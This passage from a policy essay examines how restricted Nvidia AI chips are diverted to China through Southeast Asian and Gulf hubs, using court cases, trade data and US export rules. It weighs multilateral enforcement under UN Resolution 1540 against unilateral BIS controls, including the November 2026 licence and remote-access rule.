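The best-established of the other cases comes from Houston, and the scheme began in warehouses inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used falsified shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 chips that reached China. At roughly $30,000 each, those chips would be worth about a third of the $160 million, so much of the total may be chips that never arrived.

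Prosecutors charged two other men in connection with the Houston scheme. They say that Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, obtained chips through straw buyers, who bought them in their own names on his behalf and claimed they were for American customers or for countries where exports needed no licence. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, SANDKYAN, and declared the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm, and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

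The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Tampa front company, Janford Realtor, that posed as an estate agency but never took part in a property deal. Two of the four defendants owned it, and a third supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The defendants allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

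The largest sum after Supermicro's is in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Greg Lui, who owned the technology company EarthMade Computer near Los Angeles, and others bought restricted servers, named acceptable end users on false documents and sent the goods through Malaysia and Singapore to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge to move goods rather than buy them, so transfers of that size would have been a warning to anyone who saw them.

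Less is public about the remaining two cases. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the US Department of Justice alleges that three people tried to buy servers from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. In *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the department alleges that two people in the Los Angeles area exported chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI identifies their company as ALX Solutions and estimates the quantity at about 1,600 H100s.

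| Case | Route | Value | Proved or alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston | United States to China, Hong Kong and other destinations | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Proved against Hsu and his company by guilty pleas (October 2025); alleged against Yuan and Gong |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | California to China | Tens of millions of dollars | Alleged; two people charged in 2025 |
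| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s; $3.89 million received from China | Alleged; four people charged in November 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Through Thailand | Order for 750 servers at about $170 million | Alleged; three people charged in March 2026 |
| EarthMade Computer, Los Angeles | Through Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million | Alleged; owner arrested in October 2026 |

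The older cases have since moved through the courts. By 1 December 2026, EconoTimes had counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, including the Supermicro case, and reported guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people, including some who worked for Supermicro, with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager surnamed Zhang the "central figure", and that this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. The scheme involved 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China. Because the goods were in Taiwan and its authorities chose to act, the United States did not have to wait for a suspect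 to arrive in New York.

### What trade records add

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public and commercial data for Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. The data came from Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registries. Prosecutors, by contrast, usually find a scheme through an informant, a bank record or a suspicious order.

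The trade data include 50 export shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or an average of about $268,000 each. That is close to the price per server in the EarthMade case, where Lui allegedly ordered 27 for about $7.6 million, so a typical shipment may have been a single server.

C4ADS found in Chinese government records that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers bundled the chips into much larger contracts, and the purchases went through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the country's defence industry. The records seldom show how a particular chip entered China, so they are better evidence of demand than of any route.

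The $13.4 million is much smaller than the sums in the indictments. Prosecutors say that nearly 40 times as much went to China through Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025. C4ADS believes that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. The undercount is probably severe, since a trader who declares H100s as generic computer parts will not appear in the data. The 50 shipments are best read as evidence that these routes exist, and perhaps that some traders felt little need to hide, but they are almost no help in estimating how much the routes carry.

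### How strong the evidence is for each hub

Malaysia has the most evidence against it. American prosecutors name it in the Janford and EarthMade cases, and the alleged payments to EarthMade came from Malaysian companies. C4ADS independently identified Malaysia as a route using trade data. Journalists have also reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has far fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. This evidence does not include a conviction for sending chips through Malaysia, but bank transfers, customs entries and server counts are different kinds of evidence and are unlikely to all mislead in the same direction.

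Singapore appears in the EarthMade indictment, and Singaporean prosecutors have brought fraud cases over servers sold there. It was not among the countries in C4ADS's 50 shipments, perhaps because a company in Singapore often places the order while the servers go elsewhere. Thailand appears in two American cases, but in one of them prosecutors have described only an attempt to buy servers.

The evidence for Vietnam and India is mainly the C4ADS shipments, which were small. Indonesia and Brazil do not appear in any of the cases above. They are on the list because BIS judged that they carried a higher-than-normal risk of diversion when it extended its licence requirement to them, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in November 2026. BIS may well have information it has not published, but outsiders have only its judgment to rely on.

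The best-documented case, Supermicro's, cannot be tied to a specific hub because prosecutors place Company-1 in Southeast Asia without naming its country. Epoch AI believes only that Company-1 is not Megaspeed. Hsu's guilty plea does not identify a hub in Southeast Asia or the UAE either, because the Justice Department's summary mentions China, Hong Kong and unspecified "other destinations". The two guilty pleas described here prove that large-scale smuggling happened, but not that it passed through any particular country.

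There is much less evidence that chips reach China through the United Arab Emirates. The allegation dates from at least January 2025, when Reuters, reporting on an American inquiry into the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, cited an unnamed person who said that organised smugglers were moving chips to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. Prosecutors have since brought indictments that describe shipments through Malaysia and Singapore, but none in the cases above describes a shipment through the UAE. Neither Epoch AI's list of a dozen alleged smugglers and sellers nor C4ADS's findings include an Emirati route.

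The lack of evidence about the UAE partly reflects where people have looked. C4ADS worked from Southeast Asian trade data, which would not show a crate going from Dubai to Hong Kong. Smugglers may also have had less use for the UAE. Sales of advanced chips there have needed an American licence since October 2023, so a smuggler in the UAE had to get a false story past BIS, while one in Malaysia did not. This also explains why the UAE is missing from the November list of five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the same rule restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the UAE's group.

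Public evidence shows that chips have been diverted through Malaysia, though much of it has yet to be tested at trial. The UAE is a suspected route. Dubai's role in the Khan network makes it reasonable to suspect the city, but it is not evidence of chip diversion.

### Using the chips without moving them

A Chinese company can use AI chips without bringing them to China by renting time on servers in a Malaysian data centre and working on them over the internet. This remote access was generally lawful under American rules until November 2026, provided that the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not intend a forbidden use.

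A warehouse in Johor full of Nvidia servers that mostly serve Chinese customers would look suspicious to a journalist, but its owner might not have been breaking any law before November 2026. Epoch AI leaves such computing out of its smuggling estimates for this reason. A rented data centre is also a good cover for diversion, because it gives a small company a reason to order thousands of accelerators. The false leases in the Supermicro case served that purpose. An inspector who finds the real servers running can rule out diversion, at least for that day, but learns little about who is using them.

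Remote access also leaves the host state's officials much less to find. Customs officers can in principle inspect a shipment of chips, but when a researcher in Shanghai starts a training run on machines in Malaysia, no goods cross a border, and the evidence is in the data centre's contracts and usage logs.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS decides applications case by case. It made an exception for commercial recommender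 systems, which pick products or posts for users of online shops and social media.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later begins selling significant computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must then get a licence. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) presents the change as Washington closing a loophole that Chinese firms had used, at a time when the region's data-centre industry was booming.

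The five-country licence requirement in the same rule is aimed instead at diversion. It lets BIS review a sale to Malaysia or Singapore before the servers leave. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent do not need the licence if the sellers meet reporting requirements. The remote-access control has no such exception in the agency's summary. An American cloud company can therefore take servers to Malaysia more easily than a local one, but it too must check who its customers are.

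Data centres that were serving Chinese companies when the rule came out have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future supplies of American chips.

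## The case for better enforcement in every trading state

BIS can refuse a licence before a server leaves the factory. Once the server is in a warehouse in Johor or Dubai, only local officers can open the crate, and they need a law that allows it. Several writers on the Khan network concluded that diversion continues because too many trading states lack such a law or do not apply it. They argue that each hub needs competent licensing and customs work, and courts that punish offenders.

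Albright and Hinderstein argued in 2005 that the Khan network had adapted to a system of voluntary controls that covered only some states. Its members looked for countries that had enough industry to make centrifuge parts but whose officials knew little about nuclear technology and were unlikely to ask questions. Companies there had little reason, from conscience or fear of punishment, to check a cover story. Most of the items found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once.

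Albright and Hinderstein were just as critical of South Africa and Turkey, which belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but did not properly apply the controls they had accepted. Membership even helped the smugglers, because other members shipped goods to South African and Turkish companies with almost no check on the end use. Albright and Hinderstein therefore wanted the Group to bring its existing members up to standard so that it could admit more. They also wanted members to report approved sales as well as refusals, to one another and to the IAEA, so that somebody could see everything a buyer had bought.

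Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed a binding treaty on nuclear exports, and Albright and Hinderstein outlined what it might contain. Every state would declare its sensitive exports and imports. An inspectorate, most naturally the IAEA, would check the declarations, judge whether each state's law was adequate and investigate smuggling. ElBaradei seems to have recognised how hard this would be to achieve, and no such treaty exists.

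### What Resolution 1540 requires

The nearest thing to it is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540*. The United States proposed it in September 2003, shortly before the seizure of the *BBC China*, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* attributes it to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the exposure of Khan's black market, and calls it perhaps the most far-reaching change in multilateral non-proliferation policy since the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

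The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member state. According to an analysis from Chatham House, the London policy institute, states must apparently treat any Council resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up a case against it. The UAE, Malaysia and Singapore therefore have a legal duty to control sensitive trade, although none of them belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

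The third paragraph of the resolution requires each state to have "appropriate effective" controls on exports, transit, transshipment and re-export. Each state must also control the financing and transport of such trade, establish end-user controls, and enforce criminal or civil penalties for violations. A separate clause requires border controls and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering.

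These duties apply to what the Council called related materials, meaning materials, equipment and technology that could help to make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and that appear in the relevant treaties and regimes or on national control lists. A state outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group must therefore control the goods on the Group's lists. Much of the resolution is about keeping weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, but the duty to control exports also covers shipments to a government's secret weapons programme.

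The Council left the rest to each state. It did not define "appropriate" or "effective", and it set no minimum penalty or number of inspections. It recognised that control lists are useful and called on states to develop them "when necessary". The text does not require catch-all controls, so a state could comply on paper and still have no power to stop the export of an unlisted pump, even if the exporter knew it was for a weapons plant.

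Albright and Hinderstein welcomed the resolution because it reached states that the Group did not. But they expected some developing countries to object that such obligations should come from treaty negotiations, and they thought many well-intentioned governments would need a lot of help to write and enforce the laws.

### Reports, experts and empty chairs

A committee of all 15 Council members monitors the resolution under a mandate that runs to November 2032. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025), 185 states had submitted a report on their measures and eight had not. States write these reports about themselves, and some are old. Liberia last submitted one in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The committee also encourages states to draw up voluntary action plans, and 39 had submitted at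 least one.

The committee also matches states that want help with those that offer it. By the end of 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations were offering assistance. Demand has been modest, with 33 requests from 24 states recorded in UN Press's summary of an August 2025 Council meeting. In 2025 the committee approved its first technical guide to export controls, which is also voluntary.

The committee itself is understaffed and divided. Only six of its nine expert posts were filled in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council. Russia insists that the experts work under the committee's strict direction, and the United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The committee failed to agree on a programme of work for 2025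 after six drafts, although it adopted one for 2026 at the first attempt.

It also began 2026 without a chair because of a dispute over the committee on Iran sanctions. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that Council members allocate the chairs of all their committees as a package. China and Russia refuse to include the Iran committee, which they say no longer legally exists, and the United States, Britain and France had insisted on it. The Council's monthly presidents have done only the urgent work, partly because some members fear that resuming normal work would remove the pressure to settle. A statement by 15 current and incoming elected members, in the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies* (2026), called this the longest such delay in the Council's history. The chairs had still not been appointed on 19 August.

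States can still pass laws and train their customs officers. In Southeast Asia, six of the eleven ASEAN members had export control legislation by March 2026, and their leaders were preparing a joint declaration on the subject. Officials at a forum in Manila that month said that export control systems should now be judged as much by their practice as by their licensing procedures and control lists. The Resolution 1540 committee must complete a full review of the resolution by December 2027. The diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan writes in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* that Britain wants members to use their new consensus to strengthen controls on exports and transshipment.

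### Chosen routes and successive checks

Supporters of the resolution think it important that it cover every state because smugglers can choose where to ship. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers in three hubs stop 60, 50 and 5 per cent of the illicit shipments that reach them. If smugglers know these rates and can use any of the hubs, they will all use the third. Officers will then stop only 5 per cent of all illicit shipments, and none in the first two hubs.

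If every shipment has to pass through all three hubs, the first lets through 40 per cent, the second half of those, and the third 95 per cent of what remains. Since 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.19, 19 per cent of shipments arrive and the hubs together stop the other 81 per cent.

| Change | Stopped if smugglers choose one hub | Stopped if shipments must pass every hub |
|---|---|---|
| None (60%, 50%, 5%) | 5% | 81% |
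| Best hub improves from 60% to 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Worst hub improves from 5% to 50% | 50% | 90% |
| A fourth hub opens that stops nothing | 0% | 81% |

If smugglers choose the hub with the weakest controls, a government with money for training should spend it on that hub, and only until it catches up with the next worst. The government also has to watch for new hubs, since smugglers can use a single port with no controls to bypass all the others. This is the best argument for obliging every state to control exports, rather than relying on a regime that admits only states that already have decent controls.

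If illicit goods must pass the three hubs' checks one after another, the weak hub hardly matters, because the other two would still stop 80 per cent without it. Halving the share of illicit goods that gets past any one hub halves the total that gets through, so the money should go wherever that is cheapest, which may well be a hub that already has a good customs service.

The first case assumes that smugglers know the rates and can switch hubs without difficulty. In practice they have family, bank accounts and trusted freight agents in particular cities, as Tahir did in Dubai, so they may accept some losses before they move. The second case assumes that the checks are independent. If the same forged certificate fools all the officers, the second and third checks add little, and at worst the three hubs together stop only 60 per cent, the same as the best hub alone.

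The figures also leave out second attempts. A smuggler who replaces every lost cargo must buy about 1.05 cargoes for each one that arrives if officers stop 5 per cent, two if they stop half, and more than five if they stop 81 per cent. Khan's buyers were sometimes willing to pay 50 per cent above the market price. They would not have noticed a 5 per cent loss, but a 50 per cent loss would have doubled their costs, even without counting the risk of arrest.

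Real routes mix the two cases. The Malaysian centrifuge parts passed through several jurisdictions, but the network had picked most of them. There is some evidence that smugglers move when a hub tightens enforcement. *Iranian Entities’ Illicit Military Procurement Networks* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) examined an American indictment of traders who allegedly bought electronics in the United States for Iran, including types found in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. A Dubai company, Mayrow General Trading, was at the centre of the scheme. The UAE closed Mayrow in March 2007, and a Malaysian company, Vast Solution, took on a larger role. The paper concluded that the Malaysian network seemed to have gradually replaced the Dubai one entirely. This is imperfect evidence that the closure moved the trade, because the Malaysian operation had started some months earlier and no court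 had tested the allegations at the time.

### What such a law would have changed for Khan

All of Khan's known deliveries to Libya arrived before the Council adopted the resolution. If the states on the route had already been complying with it, the biggest difference would have been in Dubai. Re-export without a licence would have been an offence there, and Emirati officers would have had grounds to hold the crates.

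If Malaysia had controlled these exports, SCOPE would have needed a licence for the casings and molecular pumps. But the shipments might well have left the port anyway, since even the country's nuclear experts did not recognise the parts. A law on brokering and financing would have helped more after the event, because prosecutors might have had a charge to bring against Tahir, whom Malaysia instead held for years without trial.

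Better enforcement would have missed other steps. If the Malaysian police were right that no control list covered the aluminium from Singapore, only a catch-all control could have stopped it, and only if the seller suspected something. Turkey and South Africa already had export laws. The centrifuge drawings and manuals, which Albright and Hinderstein considered the key to the network's success, count as technology under the resolution, but a customs officer searching containers would not find a computer file.

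Pakistan would probably have been the hardest case. It had export rules by 1998, but they exempted defence agencies, and Lin found that one official of the Export Promotion Bureau could waive them for any enterprise, apparently without audit. The 2004 act was much closer to what the Council wanted, with licences for re-export, compulsory record-keeping and an oversight board. But no statute would have restrained Khan if the government did not want him stopped, and an aide to President Musharraf said that Khan had "a complete blank check".

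### Profit and mandate

One objection is that hubs profit from light inspection, so offers of training don't change their incentive. Dubai attracts traders because goods move through it quickly and with few questions. Albright and colleagues describe Dubai as home to hundreds of front companies, and report that the UAE resisted American pressure over Mayrow for two years before closing it.

Supporters reply that the obligation has to be universal so that no port loses business to a neighbour with looser controls. Controls need not drive away honest trade either. The logistics company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UN officials in March 2026 that it already screens every shipment, customer and vendor. The UAE Mission to the UN has praised the committee's experts and their assistance to states.

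The reply is sound but incomplete, because when every state promises to enforce controls, each hub has a reason to leave enforcement to the others. The committee cannot punish a state for lax inspection, and it relies largely on what governments report about themselves. The treaty that Albright and Hinderstein described would have addressed this by sending inspectors. Without inspectors, the case depends on outside pressure or on hubs deciding that a reputation for smuggling harms them more than it benefits them.

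The second objection applies only to chips. A hub that lets centrifuge parts through breaches a duty the Security Council imposed, but neither the Council nor any supplier regime has adopted the American limits on AI chips, and China could veto any attempt in the Council. An H100 could perhaps help design a warhead, and the resolution covers goods on "national control lists" without specifying whose lists count. But few governments would accept that an American listing creates a duty for Malaysia.

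Supporters can answer that the same institutions could control both centrifuge parts and AI chips. A licensing office, trained customs officers and a re-export law work for whatever goods a state chooses to list. Governments are already discussing this extension, and semiconductors and AI were a central theme of the Manila forum. A false statement about the end user may also break a hub's ordinary fraud law, whatever the goods. A hub could therefore police AI chips, but it is not obliged to. Washington can cite the resolution to demand action on centrifuge parts, but on chips it has to persuade or pressure the hub's government.

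## The case for enforcement from Washington

Washington can often stop an AI chip before it reaches the hub, without the help of the hub's government. Khan's network could choose among workshops in several countries, but a trader who wants accelerators for a Chinese customer has far less choice, because Nvidia designs most of the chips that smugglers want. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for the first sale of almost any advanced AI chip in the world.

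An American check at the first sale matters because smugglers cannot avoid it by changing ports. In the invented example of the three hubs, smugglers who could choose a port all used the worst one, where officers stopped 5 per cent of their cargoes. Suppose that an American licensing officer reads every order first and refuses half of the illicit ones. Smugglers can still send the rest through the worst port, but only 47.5 per cent of the illicit orders arrive (0.5 × 0.95), down from 95 per cent. Washington can also improve this check without waiting for another government. However, the officer has only papers to go on, like the German official in the vacuum pump case.

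The argument works only for goods that few companies can make, such as Nvidia's H200 chip. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes how ordinary chips, of which the industry sells nearly a trillion a year, reach Russia despite strict American controls. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them American in origin. Congress acknowledged in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that controls one country applies alone to widely available goods "generally are less effective".

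### Licences, listings and fines

A licence requirement lets BIS set conditions on a sale as well as refuse it. In January 2026 BIS eased its review of applications to sell H200-class chips to China, but attached conditions, which are set out in the Federal Register. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. BIS could require the same screening from a buyer in Johor, and a buyer who lied on the application would be lying to the American government as well as to the seller.

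BIS can add a foreign company that American police cannot reach to its Entity List without a trial. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes one round that added 46 entities, most of them in Turkey, Russia and China, but two in Malaysia and one in Singapore. BIS's reasons included diverting goods to Russia and misleading officials during end-use checks. BIS would presume against granting licences to supply these entities with almost any item covered by its regulations.

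A listing can also restrict factories in third countries. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a BIS licence to send those firms the chips they had designed.

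The list's weakness is that it names companies, and a trader can register a new one in a few days. In 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the extension for a year, until 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce with China (BIS 2025). Even in force, the extension would not cover a front company whose owner on paper had no link to a listed firm.

Washington has the most power over American suppliers, which have assets it can seize and need its licences. In February 2026 BIS announced a civil penalty of $252 million against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the 2018 Act allows for penalties based on value. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95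 million, on top of fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department. It admitted that employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university that Washington links to simulations of nuclear explosions. Gerut puts total penalties and forfeitures for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China at nearly $420 million in the 12 months to May 2026.

Such fines deter a firm more or less depending on its profit and its chance of being caught. Suppose a supplier earns 50 cents on each dollar of forbidden sales and is fined two dollars for each dollar of those sales if BIS catches it. It loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds one in four. A server assembler that earns ten cents on the dollar and faces the same fine loses money once the chance exceeds one in twenty. On these invented figures, fines should worry the firms that assemble and ship servers much more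 than the firms that design chips.

Some evidence suggests that suppliers do check their buyers. The three people accused of trying to buy servers through Thailand allegedly ordered 750 in October 2023, about 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. One unnamed company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed, according to prosecutors. The buyers also seem to have worried about enforcement. In March 2024 one of them allegedly told another to delete every mention of China from a draft sales pitch, saying it would attract the American government's attention.

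The two large penalties are weaker evidence about hubs. Neither concerned AI accelerators, and in both cases the supplier's own staff or subsidiary sent the technology to China. A fine works less well when the supplier was deceived, as Supermicro says it was.

Most criminal investigations take years, according to David Rybicki, a defence lawyer quoted by Gerut, so cases that began in 2026 may produce no indictment for some time. Congress has given BIS an additional $44 million to combat illicit exports, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the export control workforce. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in its 2025 report and recommended merging BIS with the Treasury's sanctions office and other agencies into one body with real-time intelligence. It said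 that China and Russia were exploiting the gap between the controls on paper, the government's enforcement and companies' compliance programmes.

### Which hubs needed a licence, and when

The October 2022 controls required a licence for exports to China but not to the main trading hubs. For a year, a seller could ship any number of H100s to Dubai, Singapore or Kuala Lumpur without a BIS licence, unless it knew they were going on to China. Nvidia disclosed in August 2023 that Washington had begun to require licences for some customers in the Middle East, but did not name the countries.

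BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October and in force from 17 November, extended the licence requirement to several groups of countries, including the UAE's. Singapore and Malaysia were in none of these groups, so sales there needed a licence only if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

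A year later BIS tried to make the licences less of a burden for reputable buyers. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a status for foreign data centres that passed a detailed government review. Data centres with that status could receive chips without a separate licence for each order.

The Biden administration's last attempt, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered the whole world. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Eighteen close allies could go on buying with few limits, while China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. Nearly everyone else, including the UAE, Singapore and Malaysia, would get a national allocation worth roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. Under BIS's guidance, licensed chips would count against the host country's allocation,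 while a company with approved status would get its own. BIS presented the rule partly as a remedy for "serious circumvention". The research firm SemiAnalysis agreed in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the rule would make illicit re-export much harder.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. It issued advice on preventing diversion the same day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the printed regulations for another 18 months, although BIS told exporters they could ignore it.

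This left exporters unsure which rules still applied, and some seem to have assumed that the older rule on Chinese-owned buyers had lapsed too. BIS corrected them on 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence even if it took delivery in Singapore, the UAE or Malaysia. Exporters had continued to get licences for other buyers in the UAE. Microsoft, for example, said in November 2025 that it had received some to ship Nvidia chips there.

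| Period | United Arab Emirates | Singapore and Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | No general licence requirement | No general licence requirement |
| From 17 November 2023 | Licence required | Licence only for buyers with a Chinese, Macanese or embargoed-country parent |
| January to May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule published, with a national allocation; compliance not yet due | The same |
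| May 2025 to November 2026 | Older licence requirement applied in practice | Licence only for buyers with a Chinese, Macanese or embargoed-country parent |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence required | Licence required, except for American-owned buyers that meet reporting conditions |

This history provides a rough test of whether licences work, since the American indictments describe smuggling through Malaysia and none through the UAE. The comparison supports Washington's case only weakly, because of the bias in where investigators have looked and because Malaysia was building data centres quickly for other reasons. It may also show displacement, since Washington covered one hub and left two others open, giving smugglers the same choice of ports that Khan's network had.

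### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of that gap with a single document, which calls the goods "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, following an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence."

Its first part requires a licence for direct sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, re-exports to those countries and transfers within them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. That power matters because the list omits India, through which C4ADS found small shipments to China and Hong Kong.

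American-owned buyers do not need a licence if the seller reports the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The rationale is that BIS can subpoena and fine the American parent, whatever happens in Johor. This safeguard is incomplete, since the servers in the Supermicro case came from an American manufacturer and one of the accused sat on its board.

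The second part controls data centres that give "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, even in countries where the shipment itself needs no licence. It also covers indirect access, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it simply by renting through an intermediary.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses for chips. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers for the fastest version of the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts operations without the shortcut, so the speed it uses is half that, or 989.5 trillion. The H100's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and it takes about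 758 H100s to reach 12,000,000.

The threshold is about 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, which would cost about $27 million at the price per server in the EarthMade indictment. That is small for a commercial data centre but large enough to matter for AI research. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP, and the threshold is a little over a third of that number.

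TPP measures how much hardware a customer can use at once, regardless of how long, so a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings because, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole. Unconnected sites seem to count separately, so a company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten such sites, 7,000 in total, without anyone needing a licence. Unconnected sites are a poor way to train one large model, but they work well for serving a finished model to users.

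The rule also narrows the exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American parts. An exporter who knows that a server is going to a data centre above the threshold cannot use the exemption for the American chips inside.

A third part concerns foundries, since a Chinese company could have a front company in Malaysia design a chip, or pretend to, and order it from a plant in Taiwan. Foundries must already presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now left them fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country subject to licence requirements.

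BIS also warned the hubs' governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower standing in the American control system and Entity List designations for the foreign persons involved. The threat of import restrictions is unusual because a country could lose sales to the United States over chips that a private trader had diverted.

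### Whether the gap was in Washington

Critics can fairly say that American officials left open the route they now blame others for. Before 19 November 2026, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy thousands of accelerators, and no country required a licensing officer to review the order. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the older remote-access gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion that selling computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

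Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the Malaysian data centres that serve Chinese AI companies, described most of the arrangement as a system that the American government chose for good reasons. Three days before BIS released the rule, Chng (2026) argued in *Jensen is out but Nvidia chips still hard to control* that the flow of chips would be hard to control unless the rules caught up. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), linked the rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

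The objection is right about the licences and remote access, but much less so about diversion. Sending an H100 from Malaysia to China without a licence broke American rules throughout, and so did selling one in Malaysia to a firm with a Chinese parent. The missing licence requirement only made these offences easier to hide.

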